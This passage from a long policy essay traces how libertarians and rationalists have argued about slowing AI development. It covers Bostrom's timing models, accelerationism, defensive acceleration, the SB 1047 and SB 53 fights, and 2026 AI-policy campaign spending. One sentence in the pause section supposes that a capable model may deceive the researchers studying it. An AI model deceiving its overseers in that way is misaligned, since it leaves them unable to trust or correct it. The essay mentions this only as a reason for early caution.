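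Hanson also thinks people are treating AIs as a hostile out-group. He would rather see them as humanity's "mind children", descendants whose values will drift from ours just as each generation's values have drifted from its parents'. This view may comfort people who fear a strange future, but it doesn't address the concern that AI will kill them.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said it is usually better to wait until a problem appears "in a substantial form" before working on it, because resources saved now will buy more later and people will know what they are dealing with. He allowed for exceptions, but wanted an argument for each. He also doubts that regulators can slow a technology without stopping it. *AI Risk Again* gives the example of nuclear power, which he thinks rules inspired by nightmare scenarios have kept from reaching most of its potential for seventy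 years.

The example of nuclear power should worry people who want a short pause, but not those who want AI stopped for decades. For them, it is even evidence that governments can do it. As for waiting, one kind of danger has arguably arrived already. Dean Ball, who opposes nearly all AI regulation, wrote in 2026 that existing systems might let criminals attack hospitals, banks and power plants. By Hanson's own rule, work on that problem should have started. It is less clear that there would be similar warning before an AI takeover.

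### Can a pause come too early?

Matthew Barnett, who studied trends in AI, argued on LessWrong that delaying AI by a year in 2003 would have taught people almost nothing about making it safe. He thought the same was probably true of 2013 and even 2018, because safety researchers need capable models to study. In 2023 he was unsure whether a delay at that point would help, but he expected delays to become more useful as AI advanced. He later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work.

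This puts him closer to some supporters of regulation than to Andreessen, because he mainly opposed a ban on large training runs, not safety checks before release. In a separate essay that year, he argued that an indefinite pause would require something close to a world government, so he shares part of Thiel's worry but not Thiel's theological reasons for it.

Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a pause has to start early if nobody knows where the danger begins. A model capable enough to be worth studying may already be able to deceive the people studying it. And in a race between companies or countries, the leader will have the most to lose from stopping just when stopping would be most useful. Barnett's argument shows that a late pause would be better than an early one if governments could choose either, but an early pause may be the only one they can get.

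### The people who die waiting

About 170,000 people die each day of disease, ageing and other causes. Bostrom (2026) starts from this figure in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he asks when people now alive would want superintelligence to be built. He leaves future generations out. He compares the choice to that of a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering a risky operation, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

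In his first model, which is very simple, people have about 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence cured ageing, everyone might face the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, and so live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching it has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means *x* is below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the assumption that ageing is cured. If success added only 20 years to life expectancy, the highest acceptable risk would be a third.

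But 97% is the threshold for a choice between now and never. If researchers can make AI safer, it may pay to wait. In Bostrom's next model people die at a steady rate *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one, and safety work reduces the risk at a rate *r*. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*). With his death rates, the formula gives these waits:

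| Risk of extinction if launched today | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Launch now | Launch now | 1.6 years |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years |

Launching at once is usually best when progress in reducing the risk is very slow, because waiting achieves little, while very fast progress makes the wait short. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch in the model is when the chance of killing everyone has dropped to about 19%.

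That figure depends heavily on a simplification. To give people 40 more years on average, Bostrom assumes that one in 40, or 2.5%, dies every year. The actual rate is about 0.75%, because most deaths come late in life, so his model overstates deaths in the first year of a delay more than threefold. Putting 0.75% into the same formula lowers the acceptable risk from 19% to about 6% and lengthens the eight-month wait to about 11 years. This overcorrects, because people now alive will die at higher rates as they age, but it shows that the short waits are sensitive to the assumed death rate.

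Bostrom refines the model in many ways. Caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the wait, while expecting a much better life after superintelligence shortens it. The old, the sick and the poor should want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable, so giving extra weight to the worst off also shortens it. His most important refinement, which is close to Barnett's argument, assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have a system to test, then slows down as they solve the easier problems. Many versions of the model then favour what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving fast until such a system exists and then pausing for a few months or years before full use.

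He is more worried about how governments would carry out a pause. Work might move to less careful countries, or to militaries if the law exempted national security. A temporary pause might become permanent. Although Thiel named him as a legionnaire for world government, he also warns that the powers needed to enforce a pause might push the world towards totalitarianism. He prefers a pause in which the leading company uses part of its lead to work on safety, because that needs no new state powers and ends when a rival catches up. But he notes that the leading companies are currently only months apart, which leaves little time for such a pause.

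Bostrom says the models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* do not by themselves support any policy. One critic in the paper's LessWrong discussion expected people to quote them as if they did. Bostrom replied that he was examining one part of a more complicated moral view and would not defend that part as the whole. Olle Haggstrom, in *Full Speed Ahead*, read the paper as mostly in favour of rushing, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

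A total of years of life also doesn't show how those years are distributed. A plan that killed 97% of humanity and gave the other 3% another 1,400 years each would produce an average of 42 years, slightly more than the 40 people can expect now. Bostrom told a critic on this point that the simple model does not show that such a risk is acceptable. A developer who launches a superintelligence also imposes the risk on everyone without the consent that a patient gives before surgery. A consequentialist libertarian might accept the calculation, but a deontological one should reject it.

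Counting future generations would change the answer most. Bostrom himself argued in a 2003 paper that if they count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely. Parents who care about their grandchildren may feel the same without any moral theory.

### Accelerationists who reject the worry

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) began in 2022 with a few pseudonymous writers on Twitter, among them "Beff Jezos", whom Forbes later identified as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. They based the market argument on physics, claiming that living things and economies grow by finding and using energy and that intelligence is the best way of doing this. They concluded that trying to steer this process from above is futile and harmful. The founders also wrote that they had no particular loyalty to biological life, so some of them would not regard the replacement of humans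 by machines as a disaster. Even if their physics is right, it describes only what tends to happen, which is not a reason to want it.

Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 brought similar ideas to a much larger audience. He wrote that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and called such deaths a form of murder. He listed "existential risk" and the precautionary principle among the ideas he opposed. His list of recommended thinkers included Beff Jezos, Nick Land, Hayek, David Friedman, Julian Simon and Kevin Kelly. The last four were among the six writers on politics and economics whom Max More had recommended to extropians 25 years earlier.

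More and Andreessen reach similar conclusions, but under More's principle officials would estimate the danger, whereas Andreessen mostly dismisses it. In his June essay he argued that AI is mathematics and computer code, and no more likely to come alive than a toaster. People who fear extinction don't claim that AI will come alive. They worry about a system that is as good at achieving goals in the world as a chess program is at winning games, and a chess program can beat people without wanting anything in the human sense. Andreessen's point about lives saved is a good one, but he leaves out the second half of Bostrom's calculation, which weighs those lives against the risk of extinction.

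### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered Andreessen in his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". He shared Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but made an exception for AI, and put the chance of extinction at about 10%. He feared a world government with control of AI almost as much, so he proposed "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them.

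His historical example was Switzerland, where mountains made invasion hard and local self-government easy. Better air filters and faster vaccines could similarly protect people against engineered diseases, and secure software could protect them against hackers. People who can defend themselves have less need of a powerful state. This is a direct answer to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, and a libertarian can support it without denying the danger.

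Defence works better against people who misuse AI than against a superintelligence. An air filter can stop a virus that a terrorist made with a chatbot's help, but a system much more capable than its opponents could look for whatever they had failed to defend. In a second essay, in January 2025, Buterin said that if defence and liability were not enough, he would consider a "soft pause", which would cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would need new signatures from several international bodies every week to keep running. The signatures would work for all the chips or for none, so no government could use them to switch off only its rivals' chips.

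The scheme is meant to provide the benefit of a moratorium without having officials decide case by case. But a few people would still control a switch for much of the world's AI, and they would have to recognise the critical moment when it came.

### Dean Ball and the exception for catastrophes

Ball was the main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which favoured rapid development. In *Before Leviathan Wakes* he opposes pauses, bans, rules on biased algorithms and new taxes to protect jobs. He doubts that AI will try to kill or enslave people, but he wants the state to manage "catastrophic risks", meaning very large harms that people cause with AI's help.

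Ball gives four reasons. The first two are that mass death is bad and that defending the country is a basic purpose of the state. The third is that companies have too little incentive to prevent harms they could never pay for, such as a $5 trillion cyberattack by criminals using a model from Anthropic, which he valued at $800 billion. The fourth, which he considers perhaps the most important, is that once AI can serve as a weapon, the national-security agencies will want to control it and may take it away from the public altogether. He accuses many libertarians of denying the danger in increasingly elaborate ways, which he thinks only delays the problem. He would rather define a narrow role for the state now, with private institutions as intermediaries between the government and the companies.

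His position changed less in 2026 than his opponents suggested. In April 2025, before the Action Plan came out, he had already proposed that private bodies certify AI developers, who would get protection from lawsuits in return. He later argued for safeguards more openly and alongside different people. After leaving the government, he called its attempts to rein in AI companies, especially Anthropic, confused. Early in 2026, he and Ben Buchanan, a former AI adviser to President Biden, wrote a New York Times article calling for "appropriate guardrails". According to Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’*, many of his former e/acc allies then denounced him as a turncoat. Others accused him of seeking regulatory capture or of being a secret effective altruist, and he wrote *Before Leviathan Wakes* in reply.

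The charge of treachery is weak. Most libertarians who accept a state want it to provide defence, and Ball kept his objections to nearly every other AI rule. Compact raised a harder problem. Ball had written that AI might one day do enough of the state's work to make new kinds of civilisation possible, and that this intrigued him as a classical liberal. Yet he also said he distrusts plans to remake the world from above. Some AI developers expect their work to end in a single power that controls everything, an outcome Bostrom calls a "singleton". If they are right, leaving AI companies unregulated could produce the world government that libertarians fear.

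Ball replied that he does not think a singleton is likely. He compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which remade the world in ways nobody planned, often without people's consent, but left them better off in the end. He admitted that a reasonable person at the time, himself included, might have opposed it. His answer is consistent, but it depends on his forecast. If one company pulls far ahead instead of many sharing the technology, a classical liberal would need a reason to trust its owners with powers that he would never give a government.

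Those who fear extinction object instead that Ball's exception covers criminals who use AI but not AI that acts against everyone's wishes. A libertarian could also doubt his fourth reason, that a limited role for the state will prevent a larger one, because agencies often start small and grow. One reader of his essay, who mostly agreed with him, had this worry about an order the White House was reportedly preparing on reviewing models before their release. The reader hoped the review would remain a light check and not become full control.

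## What did they do when laws were proposed?

Prominent rationalists, including writers who generally dislike regulation, mostly supported the narrow AI laws that American legislators proposed after 2023. Well-known libertarians outside the rationalist community tended to oppose them, and in 2025 some wanted Congress to stop the states from passing more. This evidence covers only prominent people, because there are no known surveys of rationalists about any particular bill.

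### The six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with threats to human survival, published the six-month pause letter that Yudkowsky thought too weak. The letter called for a pause that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree to pause quickly. A libertarian could have accepted a voluntary pause but rejected a compulsory one, since companies that agree to wait are not coercing anyone.

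More than 30,000 people eventually signed the call for a pause, including some who were helping to build the technology. Elon Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, a few months later. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has given money to MIRI and other rationalist projects, had led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Both men could argue, without contradicting themselves, that there is little point in stopping alone because a pause only helps if everyone stops. However, any competing developer could use the same argument to keep going.

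Others besides Yudkowsky criticized the letter. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist close to the community who was then working on safety at OpenAI, asked whether the signers' reasoning would also have stopped the printing press and the aeroplane. Tyler Cowen, a libertarian-leaning economist at George Mason University, argued that nobody can foresee where AI will lead and that people should go ahead anyway. Scott Alexander replied that not knowing what will happen is no reason to expect it to go well.

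No leading laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one.

### What SB 1047 required

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, co-sponsored it. Rationalists had a small part in its origins. In *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, Alexander writes that somebody once asked a woman he knew to explain AI risk to a state senator. She hadn't realised that states had senators, and she worked out what to say on the drive there. A few months later she heard that the senator was thinking hard about how to help.

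The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, it also covered versions of those models that another company had spent at least $10 million modifying. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about a fifth of 10²⁶ calculations. The moratorium that MIRI proposed a year later would forbid training above 10²⁴ calculations, a hundredth of SB 1047's threshold.

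Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft and write a safety plan. Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill* explains that the developer would also have had to be able to shut the model down completely. After training, the developer would have had to test the model, and could not have released it if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling a "critical harm", in the words quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open*. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. Outside auditors would have checked the developer every year.

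Wiener weakened the bill in August 2024. He dropped a proposed new agency and the criminal penalties for lying to it, and the state could no longer seek fines for carelessness unless harm had occurred or was imminent. For the remaining violations, a court could fine a developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat violation.

The bill therefore combined disclosure, testing and liability, but required no licence.

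### Why rationalists who distrust government backed it

In Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, Alexander wrote that he was sceptical of the bill at first, because he distrusted the state senate and had seen people on Twitter claim that the bill would ban all AI. He told readers that Zvi Mowshowitz had since read the text closely and found it "actually a pretty good bill" that its critics had misrepresented.

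Mowshowitz, who campaigns to repeal other regulations, became the bill's most persistent defender in the community. In *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, he described how the bill attracted little attention until a wave of objections spread across Twitter and Substack. He thought its main requirement was modest. Anyone who spent $100 million on a model would have had to write, publish and follow safety rules of their own choosing, he wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. Aaronson also thought the bill did remarkably little, given how fiercely people argued about it (*In Support of SB 1047*).

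This support fits the consequentialist reasoning common among rationalists. The rules would have cost a handful of very large companies a small part of their budgets, and someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at even 1% would accept much higher costs. The bill left few decisions to officials, so supporting it doesn't show that these writers trusted the state more than before.

Others in the community saw more danger from officials. One LessWrong user expected the bill's proposed board to issue "best practices" on subjects like misinformation, which would push companies to censor their models. Another suggested betting on this. In the comments on Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, a user imagined Governor Gavin Newsom pressing officials to treat a political upset as a catastrophe. When someone pointed out that the bill defined critical harm narrowly, a sceptic answered that the state's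 supreme court might read it in "whatever way seems politically convenient".

### The opponents and the veto

*California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reports that the technology industry lobbied hard to defeat SB 1047. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. After the August changes, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Musk said California should probably pass it. Mowshowitz collected the final arguments in late August in *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*, and thought nearly every major player had taken a side by then.

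Dean Ball made the most careful libertarian case against it. Many readers found one of his early critiques through a link on Marginal Revolution, the blog of Cowen and his colleague Alex Tabarrok. Mowshowitz attacked the critique. Ball replied politely in Hyperdimensional's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* and recommended Mowshowitz's newsletter to his readers.

Ball still opposed the bill after Wiener weakened it. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, he conceded that if AI were already as dangerous as the bill's supporters feared, the new version would be among the "lightest touch" ways of reducing the harm. But he did not think it was, and he wanted policy to "react to known facts" rather than to anyone's guesses about the future, including his own. He and Mowshowitz agreed fairly closely about how intrusive the bill was, but disagreed about whether a legislature should act on a forecast.

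Ball later acted consistently with the principle he stated in 2024, calling for safeguards once he believed that existing models could help criminals attack hospitals and banks. A supporter of SB 1047 could answer that waiting for the facts works only if there is still time to respond once they are known.

The state senate passed the bill 32 to 1 and the assembly passed it 48 to 16, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public "a false sense of security". But Legal Dive quotes him as writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act. Mowshowitz found it hard to reconcile the veto with Newsom's statement in the same message that "safety protocols must be adopted".

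Libertarians who welcomed Newsom's veto of SB 1047 had little reason to like his argument for it, which implied rules for many more companies. Marc Andreessen had also said that governments should regulate how people use AI, because regulating the technology itself means "regulating math", according to The New York Review of Books. But rules about uses apply to every hospital, bank and employer that buys the technology, while SB 1047 would have covered only a few developers. A libertarian who wants the state to regulate as few people as possible could reasonably have preferred the bill.

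### Weaker laws that passed

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener used their report to write a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it in September 2025. In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on changes that brought the bill close to SB 53, and signed it that December.

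| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed, 2024 | Signed, 2025 | Signed, 2025 |
| Developers covered | Those who spend over $100 million training a model above 10²⁶ calculations | Those who train a model above 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Large developers, with revenue above $500 million |
| Main duties | Write and follow a safety plan, test, undergo audits, be able to shut down | Publish a safety plan and follow it, report serious incidents within 15 days | Publish a safety plan and follow it, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
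| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
| Highest fine | 10% of training cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. A company with $500 million in revenue would pay at most 0.2% of that revenue for one violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. Ball, who had fought SB 1047, praised the drafters of SB 53 for their restraint. Mowshowitz supported both bills, although neither would do much against the dangers he fears most.

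People who wanted a moratorium got very little from this legislation, as did those who wanted courts to make developers pay for near misses. The two states enacted the part of SB 1047 that Ball and Mowshowitz could both accept.

### Federalism or deregulation?

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the clause as a condition for receiving some federal broadband money, and on 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The clause's supporters failed to add a similar ban to the annual defence bill that autumn. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening states with the loss of broadband funds.

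Libertarians had two principles to choose from, federalism and lighter regulation. Federalism is the view that the national government should leave most matters to the states. People and companies can leave a state with bad laws, and other states can learn from its mistakes. Hayek's argument that knowledge is scattered also supports federalism, because fifty legislatures try more things than one. A ban on state AI laws gives up these advantages for lighter regulation.

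The other principle is free trade within the country. SB 1047 would have applied to any company doing business in California, and Brice writes that it would have set a national standard in practice. Legal Dive reports that 32 of the 50 largest AI companies are in the state. If every chatbot follows California's rules, a Texan who dislikes them cannot avoid them by staying in Texas. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a similar argument in 2024, when he proposed that Congress declare a "learning period" in which states could not pass their own AI rules, since a start-up can hardly comply with dozens of different laws.

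Thierer's argument is strong against laws that govern every business that uses AI, but weaker against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which are very similar to each other and exempt start-ups from most or all of their requirements. The ban would also have replaced the state laws with little, because Congress had passed no AI safety law. This was the main objection for anyone who thought extinction was a real possibility. Mowshowitz opposed the ban, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it too blunt in The New York Times and asked for a national disclosure rule instead.

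Rand Paul, the senator most closely identified with libertarian ideas, voted to remove the clause. But Cruz also voted to remove it once it was clear he had lost, so that vote is poor evidence of anyone's principles. Ball took a middle position after he left the government. He proposed that Congress block several kinds of state AI law for three years and require the largest developers to publish their safety plans.

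Libertarians and rationalists judged whether federal law should override state AI laws mainly by what it would do to AI, and few put federalism first. Libertarians who wanted less regulation asked the federal government to overrule the states, and rationalists with no record of defending states' rights defended California's right to regulate AI.

### The campaign money

Andreessen Horowitz's founders supported Trump in 2024, when the Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. In August 2025 their allies launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums). The network supports light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) uses official filings to show that Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25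 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million.

A rival network, Public First, which supports stronger safeguards, followed a few months later. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave much more to a connected nonprofit, on the condition that the money not go towards elections. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts that gift at $40 million.

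Both networks have links to the rationalist and transhumanist communities, though neither is itself a rationalist or transhumanist organisation. Andreessen's manifesto recommends many of the writers the extropians read, and several of Anthropic's founders and early investors were close to effective altruism. Rationalists also gave money themselves. In October 2025 Eric Neyman, an alignment researcher, asked LessWrong readers to consider donating to Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan.

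That primary, in June 2026, became the year's most expensive for a House seat. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's analysis gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, or 42% of the two networks' spending on primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher. But Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, notes that Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so a supporter of regulation won despite the millions Leading the Future spent.

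Gage counts $27.9 million in spending up to 6 November by super PACs that favour light regulation, and $44.4 million by those that favour more. The pro-regulation groups therefore spent about 60% more, and part of their money came from a rich company, contrary to the usual picture of a few worried activists facing rich companies.

The results in November depended much more on party than on AI. The table shows some of the races that either network entered, with its spending where known.

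| Race | Leading the Future backed | Public First backed | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Republican, $4.8 million with an allied group | – | Democrat |
| Montana 1st | Republican, $590,000 | – | Democrat |
| North Carolina 1st | Republican, $509,000 | – | Democrat |
| Florida 25th | Democrat, $260,000 | Republican, $857,000 | Democrat |
| Alabama 2nd | – | Republican, $960,000 | Democrat |
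| Colorado 8th | – | Democrat, $600,000 | Democrat |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | Republican, $274,000 | Republican |

The Democrat won all of these races except Nebraska's, where the Republican's main opponent was an independent. Florida's was the only race in the table where the networks backed opposing candidates, and the side that wanted light regulation won because it had chosen the Democrat. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, adds that most of the races the AI and cryptocurrency industries entered were for safe seats that their candidates were always going to win.

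In an exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, and voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Those campaigns were mostly about the buildings' local effects, which have little to do with the risk of extinction. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI had not decided the congressional elections but that strong AI laws were now much more likely. The Democrats Public First supported included Scott Wiener, who won the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi, an opponent of SB 1047, had held for decades.

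### Calls to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Musk, Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the call. Of the four, only Musk had signed the 2023 letter.

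In November, Amodei proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training runs. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause. The plan goes well beyond SB 1047, which gave officials no power to stop a training run in advance, but it is far milder than the moratorium MIRI wants.

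David Sacks, an investor and adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge fits outside testing, which costs a small company a larger share of its budget than a big one, and the power to block training, which a government could use against Anthropic's rivals. It fits a compulsory wait less well, because a wait hurts the company that is furthest ahead most, and Anthropic is one of the leaders. Sacks's objection is libertarian, but he serves an administration that uses federal power to fight state laws.

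Anthropic also faced the opposite accusation. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers complained that the company warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it, and had dropped its promise to pause on its own if necessary. Over 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), they ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists. They included Max Tegmark, who leads the institute behind the 2023 pause letter, and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long dismissed fears of extinction by AI.

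People with such different views could agree on the statement because it criticized a company and didn't propose a law. Someone who wants AI stopped can object that Anthropic is racing to build it, while an accelerationist can object that Anthropic frightens legislators about a technology it sells. They would probably disagree if they had to vote on Amodei's bill.

The statement also exposed a disagreement among people who accept the danger. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, describe it as a choice between persuading developers to stop and keeping the most responsible ones ahead. Someone who distrusts government could take either side. They may prefer to trust a careful company, or may want a simple ban because it leaves officials little to get wrong.

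### Winning over conservatives

Rationalists who wanted laws from a Republican government had few conservatives to make their case, as the surveys of LessWrong users and alignment researchers showed. One LessWrong user blamed the in-person community in Berkeley, saying it had absorbed the city's politics and become unwelcoming to conservatives. A member of the team that runs some of the community's venues replied that its events had recently developed a culture more distinct from Berkeley's.

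AE Studio, the company that surveyed the alignment researchers, tried to fill the gap. In November 2024, soon after Trump's election, it published "Making a conservative case for alignment" on LessWrong. The post argued that keeping humanity in control of its future is conservative in the most basic sense, and that alignment research could serve national security because reliable AI is more useful. It made a case for research and investment, which Republicans are more likely to support than regulation.

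Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist with ties to effective altruism, spoke about AI risk at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington in September 2025. National conservatives want a strong state that protects religion, families and domestic workers, which makes them among the least libertarian groups on the American right. They object to AI because they expect it to destroy jobs, weaken faith and let Silicon Valley executives rule without loyalty to the nation.

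Rationalists discussing these complaints online disagreed about whether to ally with conservatives. One participant said it was enough if conservatives wanted to stop the development of human-level AI "for whatever reason", since allies don't have to agree about everything. Another doubted that people who want the United States to leave the United Nations would ever support a treaty with China to control computing power. A third thought conservatives were mainly annoyed that chatbots did not take their side in the culture war, and would change their minds if chatbots did. The sceptics agreed that conservatives could help in single campaigns, such as the one against the federal ban on state AI laws, where several Republicans had joined Democrats.

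Libertarians have another reason to hesitate, because many people now hostile to AI, on the right and the left, also want to restrict trade or stop companies from automating jobs. To get their help in preventing extinction, libertarians might have to support a much larger state than any safety law requires.

Public First tried to avoid choosing a party by running one super PAC for Democrats and one for Republicans. Gage describes other critics of the industry, the "AI populists", who instead want the Democrats to become the party that stands up to AI companies. They are funded by technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. All ten candidates the populists spent against in the general election lost, nine of them Republicans in a terrible year for the party. Most of the Republicans Public First supported also lost, which makes it harder to persuade other Republicans that supporting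 AI safety brings any reward.

The fear of partisanship has a practical basis. The morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and 261 representatives. Even then, a safety bill would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a Trump veto would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House.

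## Have these politics shaped how the field responded to AI risk?

Distrust of government probably helped turn the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, towards building a safe AI itself instead of asking for laws. It is harder to show that libertarian politics held back the wider field, which was tiny until about 2015 and had other reasons to leave governments alone. Some critics argue that the fear of AI is itself a product of Silicon Valley's ideology. Some of the history they cite is real, but it doesn't establish whether the danger exists. Critics on the right, meanwhile, accuse the same people of wanting too much government.

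### Plans for programmers

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) told the extropians' email list how open-source programmers could start an AI industry and reach the singularity by 2010. They would write a "seed AI", which he described as a program that improves itself until it can "decide what to do next". At the time, he was trying to hasten superhuman intelligence and had not yet concluded that it was likely to be dangerous.

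Yudkowsky soon began to worry about what goals such a program would have. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) explained how to design a benevolent one and included a chapter on policy. He put a minus sign beside regulation and "relinquishment" (Bill Joy's proposed ban), and a plus sign beside "selective support" (backing some projects over others). He expected any rules from Congress to be "completely unworkable". He also thought them unnecessary, because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were most likely to make AI friendly.

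The remark about Congress is a familiar libertarian complaint, but the one about researchers is closer to a faith in clever people, which Yudkowsky has since abandoned. He now expects the work of the leading AI companies to kill everyone, even though they employ many of the brightest researchers.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, called the institute's neglect of politics a "fundamental error" in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003). He argued that companies and governments would decide what the most powerful AIs valued, whatever their researchers wanted, so companies would build AIs to pursue profit and governments would build them to pursue power. He expected the dangerous machines to cost $5 billion and belong to rich organisations, which was a good forecast. He thought only a public movement strong enough to win regulation could make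 AI serve everyone.

Yudkowsky answered by asking for one rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would make a safe outcome more likely. He said no supporter of regulation had yet been able to give him one. Hibbard (2003) replied three days later in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. Under his rule, any machine that could learn and perform more than about 10¹⁵ operations a second would have to start with human happiness as its only goal. It would learn to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language. Inspectors would sit inside the design teams of licensed projects. Powerful chips would stop working in large clusters unless they had a certificate, and treaties would set up a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

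Much of this resembles MIRI's 2025 proposal, which also relies on computing limits, monitored chips and an international agency. A single H100 chip does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so Hibbard's limit was even lower than MIRI's limit of sixteen chips, though he would have exempted harmless uses. It was therefore possible to describe an enforceable rule in 2003, more than 20 years before MIRI wrote its own.

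But Hibbard's rule would have had nothing to regulate until 2008, when a supercomputer first reached his limit. The goal he wanted to make compulsory was also a poor one. Yudkowsky later objected that an AI trained to produce smiles might fill the universe with tiny smiling faces. A government that adopted the rule would have enforced a dangerous design, which is a good reason to do the technical work first, even for someone who trusts government completely.

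### How Yudkowsky's view of governments changed

In a 2008 paper for a book that Bostrom co-edited, Yudkowsky sorted plans for reducing risk by how many people had to cooperate. He thought that plans needing everybody were unworkable, and that plans needing a majority could work only after a movement had spent decades winning over the public and defeating its opponents. He preferred plans that a small group could carry out alone. His reasons had more to do with time and effort than with the rights of the state.

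His forecasts of how AI would arrive also left legislatures no time to respond. In a 2011 debate with Hanson, he imagined a small team in a basement using a few new insights to build an AI able to reprogram itself. He expected the jump to superintelligence to take "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, suggested in 2003 that Hibbard and the institute were really divided over how fast AI would advance, because regulators would have something to work on only if progress was gradual.

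Hanson is the best evidence against the objection that libertarians find the sudden leap attractive because it makes politics irrelevant. He is at least as sympathetic to markets as Yudkowsky, and he has spent years arguing that a sudden leap is very unlikely. A better explanation is a mistake that people with any politics can make. Thomas (2024) writes in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* that transhumanists often expect technology to change the world so radically that present social conditions cease to matter.

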